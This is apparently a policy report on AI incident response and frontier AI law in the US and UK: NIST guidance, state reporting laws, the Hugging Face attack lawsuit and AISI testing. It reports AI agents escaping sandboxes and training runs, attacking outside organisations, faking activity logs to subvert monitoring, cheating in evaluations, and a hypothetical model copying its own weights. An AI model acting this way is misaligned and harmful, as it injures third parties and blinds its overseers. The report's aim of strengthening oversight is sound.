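NIST Internal Report 8621 explains why ordinary incident response needs changing. It collects the judgements of the more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society who took part in the May workshop. It does not measure how often each problem occurs, but several of the problems follow directly from how agents work.

Security software commonly monitors networks, devices and user accounts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants said this software may miss a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent using its permissions for the wrong purpose. They wanted records of the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Those records may also be the only evidence of what happened, because an AI system may respond differently when investigators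 repeat the same conditions.

Records such as prompts, outputs and logs of tool use may contain medical details or trade secrets, and MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting this information. Green advises companies to settle their retention and privacy rules before an incident. This is good advice, because a company that deletes its logs every month could destroy the evidence before anybody asks for it.

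Agents are harder to contain, too. A security team can often isolate an infected computer by disconnecting it, but an agent may hold working credentials for many services, and the team then has to cancel its permissions on each one. Participants also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond.

A model developer, a cloud provider and a reseller may each hold some of the necessary evidence, and none has to help the others unless a contract or law requires it. Participants therefore recommended contract terms on incident notices, audit rights and evidence. Federal agencies could require these terms when they buy AI services. The terms would help agencies, and perhaps other customers who copied them, but not an organisation that has never bought the product.

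NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide, possibly in two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and the other on misuse, malfunctions and other harmful behaviour. This could fill some of the gaps that the word "uninstructed" leaves in the Key Practices. NIST has set no deadlines for the work.

### The White House Accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for AI safety. The accord has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome finding would break its promise, but the dismissal would not in itself be illegal.

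The accord and the Key Practices could still strengthen each other. Auditors could use the practices as a fairly detailed checklist, checking, for example, whether an agent can access its own monitors or whether anyone has rehearsed a shutdown. A board committee could refuse to let a test resume until the company had fixed the fault. How much this protects the public depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may examine and whether anyone outside the company sees the findings.

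On 4 October the administration announced a Super Intelligence Force. A central body could be useful because the Key Practices describe what companies should do but do not specify which federal agency would lead the response to a serious control incident. Creating the body does not give the government new legal powers. To order a developer to stop a training run, the government would need to find authority in an existing statute or ask Congress for new authority.

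The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is also conducting an inquiry into AI developers, though this does not mean that any of them broke the law. Unlike CAISI, the FTC can compel companies to provide information and bring cases against those that deceive consumers. It could therefore bring a case against a developer that advertised safeguards it did not use, even if the developer had promised them voluntarily. The FTC is still a poor substitute for a safety regulator, because a developer can lower its risk of a deception case by promising less.

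The administration has continued to rely on cooperation. On 2 December it said it was bringing AI developers, cloud providers, chip companies and infrastructure operators together to strengthen their defences against AI-enabled attacks. The administration added that AI advances do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The same day, eight technology companies issued a statement supporting the government's advice to adopt encryption that future quantum computers could not break. Such encryption would protect data from some attackers but would not stop an agent that had obtained a valid password.

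### Federal plans for the gravest cyberattacks

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016, contains federal plans for a "black" cyberattack, the gravest kind, according to a November 2026 Newsweek report recounted by the Greek news site Enikos. CISA published a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The draft grades incidents from Level 0 (unconfirmed or insignificant) to Level 5 (an imminent threat to critical infrastructure, stable government or American lives). At Level 3, officials expect a measurable effect on national security, public safety or the economy.

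A special coordination group would run the federal response to a major incident. The FBI would investigate and counter the threat, CISA would help the affected organisations, and intelligence officials would analyse the attack, according to the Newsweek passages Snyder quotes in *The U.S. Government Has Developed A Plan For A Catastrophic Level 5*.

The plan seems to cover AI incidents that are also cyberattacks with serious effects. Its levels depend on the consequences, so an agent that disabled a regional power grid could reach Level 5 even if nobody directed it. However, the FBI's task of countering the threat suits a criminal or a hostile state better than an American company's runaway agent. The company may be able to stop the agent in minutes, so the coordination group would need to reach its engineers immediately. If the agent had copied itself elsewhere, the group would also need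 to reach the cloud providers.

Many other AI incidents would fall outside the plan or rank near the bottom of the scale. As in the EU, a plan for cyberattacks would help little if a model gave usable advice on growing a pathogen. An agent that left its test environment but did no damage might rank at Level 0 or 1, even if it had exposed a fault shared by every agent of its kind.

The cybersecurity definition used in CISA's first exercise on AI incidents can miss an agent that causes harm while working normally. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts rehearsed incidents that endanger an AI system, another system that it enables or creates, or the information on either. The incident also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. An agent's break-in to a freight company's server might not qualify, because the agent doesn't enable or create the server and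 might be running smoothly. The October definition of a control incident solves this problem in the guidance for developers. The national plan would benefit from a similar definition, with a rule for deciding when a control incident is serious enough to bring in the coordination group.

### Cooperation without a duty to report

The voluntary approach has been fairly quick. NIST, NSA and CISA published the Key Practices five months after the May workshop, while the EU's systemic-risk duties took two years to go from legislation to enforcement. The agencies drew on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely, and members of an industry consortium's task group on agent monitoring and containment commented on the text. Guidance is also easier to revise than a statute, which matters because a new generation of agents can make last year's controls inadequate.

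Companies may also speak more freely to an agency that cannot fine them, as in aviation's no-blame investigations. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes the continuous sharing of safety knowledge from formal notices to a government authority. A voluntary system suits this kind of sharing because engineers can discuss a fault before they know exactly what happened. Green expects the Key Practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, and to influence contracts, insurance and lawsuits. If she is right, ignoring them could cost developers money even without a new statute.

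The lack of a duty to report is still a serious defect. Companies have the least reason to volunteer a report when an incident is embarrassing or suggests that they should delay a profitable model. CAISSI could receive candid accounts of small failures but none of the worst one, and would have no way of knowing that anything was missing. Companies must meet existing cybersecurity reporting duties, but those may not cover an agent's misconduct in a test environment.

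The approach also does little for organisations affected by other parties' agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of the security company Mitiga counts about 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised agent activity between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. His company stands to gain if such organisations buy better defences, but his point about timing is strong. OpenAI informed Australia 84 days after one breach. Companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, so a victim that learns of an intrusion that late has less than a week to save the evidence.

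The Key Practices ask developers to notify these victims and share records, but the victims have no right to that help. The Mitiga founder advises companies to write notification terms into their contracts with AI vendors. This works for customers, but the freight company has no contract with the developer whose agent entered its server. Only a legal duty on the developer would reliably protect a business in that position.

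Congress is considering narrower measures. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Senator Edward Markey introduced another bill in September to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would not regulate companies. The first bill would leave out developers that do not supply the Pentagon, and the board could investigate only the incidents it heard about. For now, the legal duties written specifically for frontier AI incidents are in state laws, including California's.

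## Incident reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier AI developers to report certain incidents to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face was a hard case under California's law, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

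### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the first training run and later fine-tuning, according to the text reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties. A start-up with little revenue that trains such a model would therefore have to report incidents but not write a safety framework.

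A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models used only inside the company, including the risk that such a model gets around oversight. The company sets its own thresholds and can change them, but it must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

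The act mainly addresses catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

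Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count.

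Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable by itself, although the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report it. In the earlier freight-company example, the agent left its test and read a few files. That would have been a critical safety incident only if the agent had also misled the developer's monitors and shown a higher catastrophic risk.

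The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

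The 24-hour rule is flawed because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control usually becomes one only after somebody has been hurt. If an agent took over the controls of a chemical plant but had not yet injured anyone, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to alert anyone, even if an explosion was likely within hours.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are probably the state's best chance of an early warning. For example, a developer could report that an agent keeps probing the limits of its test environment months before the agent escapes, but only if the developer assessed this behaviour and thought it worth including.

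Employees are another possible source of information about incidents. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and they can sue an employer that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

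### How New York and Illinois differ

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Models above 10^26 operations | Frontier models; most duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
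| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Civil enforcement by the Attorney General only |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul and legislators agreed on much lower penalties, which eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists.

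New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the wording quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), so a company that investigates slowly can report long after the first signs of an incident and still meet the deadline. Suppose engineers notice strange logs on 1 March and conclude on 9 March that they have a critical safety incident. The New York report is due on 12 March. California's is due on 24 March if the company "discovered" the incident when it reached that conclusion, or on 16 March if the first strange log was enough.

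The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could specify how much evidence of an incident starts the reporting period. California's SB 53 is less flexible. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to review the definition of an incident.

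Illinois adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer then publishes a redacted report. The audit should catch a developer that promises to monitor its agents but doesn't. It will be less useful against a developer whose framework promises little, because the auditor mainly checks compliance, not whether the thresholds are sensible.

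Illinois also lets employees use the Attorney General's workplace hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York will therefore depend more on what companies choose to report.

Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also concern outside checks. SB 813 grew out of a proposal for the state to recognise private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405 grew out of a proposal to register AI auditors and let the public report their misconduct. Such measures could make audits more trustworthy, but neither proposal expands the range of incidents that developers must report.

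### California's first year

The number of reports that California has received is not public. SB 53 exempts incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year. No company or official appears to have said publicly that any 2026 incident was reported under SB 53.

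Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The same article says that SB 53 also did not cover later disclosures about agents at Anthropic and Meta.

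Snow's conclusion is easy to defend on three of the four definitions, since nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. It is harder to defend on the fourth, which covers deception. That clause excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. In late August, after Snow's testimony, the research group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like an attempt to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could still argue that the faked logs did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the clause sets no standard for deciding this.

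OpenAI itself has since asked for a broader law. In August it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not cover an agent that broke into a company's server and was stopped before it reached any files.

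In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, the omission could violate SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. The state does not appear to have announced a finding on the allegation or a penalty against any company under SB 53.

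California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in August, and his office announced a subpoena at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

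The investigation has revealed more about incidents than the reporting system has. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made 27 of these incidents public. A loss of control need not involve a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. But if the figure is roughly right, outsiders did not know about most of OpenAI's incidents until a prosecutor demanded information. Even then, according to the complaint, OpenAI supplied mainly public material and redacted messages.

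The penalties under the older laws may be small. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 violations would cost them $400,000. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently, for instance by the number of misled customers. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the practices and a judge to order the company to change them. Such an order would matter more for safety than the payments.

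### Who could order a model stopped

The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives from developers and may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. SB 53 does not give the office the power to order a developer to halt a test, disconnect an agent or withdraw a model. The laws in New York and Illinois do not appear to give a state agency that power either. The Attorney General can ask a judge for an injunction, and judges can act within hours in urgent cases, but Bonta filed his suit four months after the attack.

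*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government the means to check their claims. It calls on California to work out how to triage incident reports and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the state is gaining some expertise. An expert there could quickly spot a report of a dangerous incident, but would then have to persuade someone else to act on it.

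California nearly adopted stronger measures in SB 1047, which would have required developers to maintain a kill switch and undergo annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He may be right, but the kill switch would have done little in that case, because OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. A kill switch would have been more useful on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a training run. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes and that the run continued for another two hours.

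Mengesha and colleagues favour preparing legal powers before a crisis. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that emergency powers need objective triggers, narrow scope and end dates. Its worry is reasonable, because a loosely drafted power to stop dangerous AI could let a governor punish a company he disliked or keep a competitor's product off the market. Governments are also often slow to give up emergency powers. California's COVID-19 emergency, for example, lasted almost three years.

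The objection is strongest against vague powers, which are what California would have to rely on now. Its governor can proclaim a state of emergency when conditions put people and property in extreme peril, and the statute lists cyberterrorism as one possible cause. The proclamation has no fixed end date, and it is unclear whether the governor could use it to stop a training run. A power written specifically for AI could be much narrower. For example, it could let the state order a developer to disconnect an agent that was inside another organisation's systems without permission, if the developer had not stopped it within an hour of finding out. The order could cover only that agent and its copies, and expire after three days unless a judge extended it.

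This trigger is fairly objective because each condition can be checked against logs. An objective trigger is much harder to write for a model that gives usable advice on making a pathogen. Waiting for a death would be objective but far too late, while a finding that the model is dangerous depends on judgement. The state could use the thresholds in the developer's own framework and order the developer to suspend a model that crossed one. Developers would then have a reason to set vaguer thresholds, so the state would probably need to set some minimum thresholds of its own.

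The legislators who wrote the three state laws seem to doubt that governments will move fast enough. In September, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois urged leading AI companies to negotiate a common agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They said the agreement should not replace state or federal action.

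### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration has tried to limit state regulation of AI. A December 2025 executive order called for Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws and threatened to reduce federal broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether the lawsuits succeed and whether states need the money. The Federal Communications Commission had also opened an inquiry suggesting it might use its regulatory authority to override state laws. Twenty-four attorneys general opposed the inquiry, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

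Congress could override the states more securely, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Congress does not appear to have passed an overriding law since, and no court appears to have blocked any of the three state laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the executive order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following July. OpenAI now says state laws could form the foundation for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

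SB 53 already allows California's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but breaking it would still violate California law. The voluntary federal Key Practices would be a weak candidate for designation.

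A federal statute overriding AI-specific state laws could end the state reporting duties without blocking Bonta's lawsuit, because unfair competition and public nuisance laws apply to every kind of business. California could then still sue a developer over an incident it knew about, but it would have lost one of its few ways of learning about incidents.

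## The United Kingdom's testing institute and crisis planning

The United Kingdom has one of the best-funded public institutes for testing frontier models, but no law written for those models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the government in 2023, examines many models before their public release. Neither AISI nor any British regulator has a specific power to block the release of a dangerous model. AI also fits poorly into the government's long-established system for ranking national emergencies and preparing for them.

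### Access by agreement

AISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at an international summit the previous November, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

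AISI may be unable to test a model even when its developer is willing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from the newest American models. By 12 October 2026 AISI was testing such models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law giving AISI a right of access would probably not have overcome the block, because an American company will obey its own government first.

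AISI's main advantage is its resources. Its American counterpart, CAISI, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Developers presumably cooperate partly because they get skilled testing in return.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, finds that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. If AISI's testers concluded that a model could break into well-defended networks, but its developer thought the safeguards adequate, the developer could still release it immediately. AISI could publish its findings or brief ministers, who would have to look for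 a usable power in laws written for other purposes.

### What AISI tests and publishes

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 frontier systems, covering cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, among other subjects. The institute also studies how well chatbots persuade people and whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. In June 2026 AISI released parts of its evaluation software, adding to Inspect, the testing toolkit that Shanghai AI Laboratory has used. Testers in other countries can therefore repeat some of this work instead of having to trust the results.

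Some of AISI's research concerns the reliability of tests. AISI says a model is "cheating" when it strays outside its task or breaks the testers' rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) summarises the finding that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. Cheating can also inflate a score, so a tester who misses it may overestimate the model's abilities.

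### Cyberattacks and the doubling time

AISI's work on cyberattacks is the clearest British example of early warning. Its researchers estimate the length of the tasks that models can complete without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, it multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months, so a small change in the doubling time makes a large difference within two years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the two estimates below; the growth figures follow from the formula.

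| Date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 34 times |

Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend. This caution is reasonable, since there are only two new data points.

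The institute also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model starts with some access and must carry out a long attack. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The May results in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* show that Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

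Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence. But an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 percent. Real defenders might notice the failures and block the next attempt, so this figure is at best a rough upper bound.

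Officials can use a trend line to estimate how long they have to prepare. Suppose models can now complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the government wants hospitals to replace their oldest software before models can complete 64-hour tasks. Those three doublings would take 24 months on the November estimate but only 14 on the February one. Officials who planned in November would have lost ten months of preparation time when AISI revised its figure.

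The line does not show the task length at which models become dangerous, or who will use them against whom. Officials also need forecasts about attackers and their targets, such as one from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. An electricity company can act on this forecast more easily than on a doubling time, because it knows which systems to replace.

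### An incident in AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI (2026) later disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs of one challenge. Investigators counted 19 such actions. They contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

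Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Neither model was commercially available in the configuration AISI used, so the rate of about one run in twelve cannot be assumed to apply to ordinary customers, and AISI itself asks for "caution and nuance". Still, nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, so the incident revealed a danger that measuring ability cannot capture.

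### From warnings to government decisions

The government does not appear to have tied any measure to a particular AISI score, so any response to a worrying result depends on ministers paying attention. Several government actions in 2026 fit AISI's warnings about cyberattacks. The UK government's *Call to action for AI companies* describes a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge for businesses, £90 million to strengthen smaller firms' defences, and an invitation to AI companies to help build defensive tools. In an open letter, the government urged business leaders to obtain a basic security certificate and join the NCSC's free early warning service. AISI's warnings may have influenced these actions, but officials had other reasons to strengthen cyber defences.

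In the best-documented case, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes a passage in which AISI said it believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

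AISI's advice had reached the head of government and become public policy within two days. But Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and was dealing with a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he said AI tools had enabled. The letter may have been decisive, or it may only have supplied quotations for a decision already made. Neither the committee nor the proposed compact restricts any AI model.

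### Why the risk register leaves a gap

British emergency planning starts from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which ranks risks by likelihood and impact. The public National Risk Register is based on it. Mengesha and colleagues report that the NSRA excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or whose likelihood is assessed at below 1 in 100,000 a year.

The two-year horizon leaves little time to prepare. If experts expected a model to be able to attack a power grid unaided in three years, the assessment would not cover that risk today. Once it did, the government would have at most two years to pass a law, hire specialists and rehearse. On AISI's February estimate, the length of the tasks that models can complete would grow 34-fold in those two years.

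The minimum likelihood for including a risk in the assessment is very low, and some forecasts put extreme AI risks well above it. But assessors have to estimate the likelihood as a number, which is difficult with so few past AI incidents to go on. One assessor could defend 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a million, and only the first estimate would keep the risk in the assessment.

The register also classes AI as a chronic risk (a long-running pressure) rather than an acute risk (an event that calls for an emergency response). That label suits gradual effects such as the loss of entry-level jobs, but not sudden events such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital's network. Planners might cover a break-in like this under ordinary cyberattacks, but that would leave out dangers such as AI advice on growing a pathogen, as it does in the EU and the United States.

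The National Capabilities Assessment (NCA) tests whether the government could respond to a crisis. In 2026 the Cabinet Office led an assessment of all 23 national response capabilities, and for the first time a red team, a group assigned to find weaknesses, challenged it. Mengesha and colleagues say that the NCA is the only current British route for preparing for an acute AI crisis, and that no department is responsible for working out which capabilities such a crisis would require. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030, but they mostly describe what the world might look like rather than what officials would need to do.

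### Rating capabilities against many scenarios

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to fill this gap without first deciding which AI crisis is most likely. Planners would build a varied set of scenarios, rate each government capability against each scenario, and then choose a rule for setting priorities.

Crisis scenarios have to be varied deliberately. An American list of national capabilities was once skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the 15 planning scenarios behind it were about terrorism. The team therefore chose three either-or dimensions for each of four classes of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For loss of control, the dimensions are whether a few actors or many have the technology, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has begun to improve itself. Three dimensions give eight combinations, and the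 team looked for a scenario to match each. Where several matched, it preferred the most severe one.

A capability combines a function with a target. For example, "contain" combined with "compute" is the ability to cut off the machines a model runs on. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, an unreleased model copies its weights to machines rented from a cloud provider. The developer notices and calls the government at 5 p.m. By Wednesday morning, the model will have copied itself to other providers.

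Raters first identify when the government would act. This is the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know of it and agree to act, and the measure could still reach its target. In this scenario, the government knows nothing at 9 a.m., and all three conditions are met at 5 p.m. To avoid crediting one capability with the effects of another, raters assume that the government lacks any other capability needed beforehand, such as detection, so the warning comes from the developer.

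The ratings below are invented to illustrate the procedure.

| Criterion | What raters ask | Illustrative rating |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes, a copy is running outside the developer's control |
| Effectiveness, 1 to 3 | How much would it change the outcome? | 3, it stops the only stray copy |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes, the provider refuses to act without a legal order |
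| Externalities, 1 to 3 | How much harm would the measure itself do? | 2, other customers lose their service for a day |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No |

To rate deployability, raters must also judge timing, because a government that waits has longer to improvise but may find that the measure no longer works. They rate deployability at the last moment before delay would make the measure less effective or more harmful. In this case, that is late on Tuesday, before the model reaches other providers. Officials would have little more than a day to find a legal power, someone entitled to use it and the right engineer at the provider, so a government that wanted this capability would have to prepare it in advance.

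Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability passes in a scenario if it applies, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for externalities. The cut-off passes this rule and a stricter one that requires an effectiveness score of 3, but it fails a "do-no-harm" rule that allows only an externalities score of 1. Planners repeat the exercise for every scenario and count how often each capability passes. A new government with different priorities could apply another rule to the same ratings.

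In the pilot, the choice of rule mattered most for capabilities that decide the outcome of a crisis. The ability to mobilise institutions ranked first under most rules but met the strict effectiveness rule in only 4 percent of scenarios. The ability to contain a deployed system met it in 32 percent, the highest share. Coordination therefore often helps but seldom ends a crisis by itself. The gap between what was needed and what officials could improvise was larger in loss-of-control scenarios (62 percent) than in cyber scenarios (36 percent), where governments already have teams and procedures.

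These figures are too weak to guide spending. The pilot rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. It covered 364 of the 1,820 possible combinations of capability and scenario, judging each on up to five criteria. A different team would also have chosen different scenarios. The deployability ratings are for a generally competent government rather than Britain's, so a national plan would need a separate check of British staff and legal powers.

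Two of the team's recommendations are sensible even if every rating is wrong. The government should name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis, and check whether officials have working contacts at AI developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. Both steps cost little and are hard to do well once a crisis has begun.

### Preparing for a loss of control

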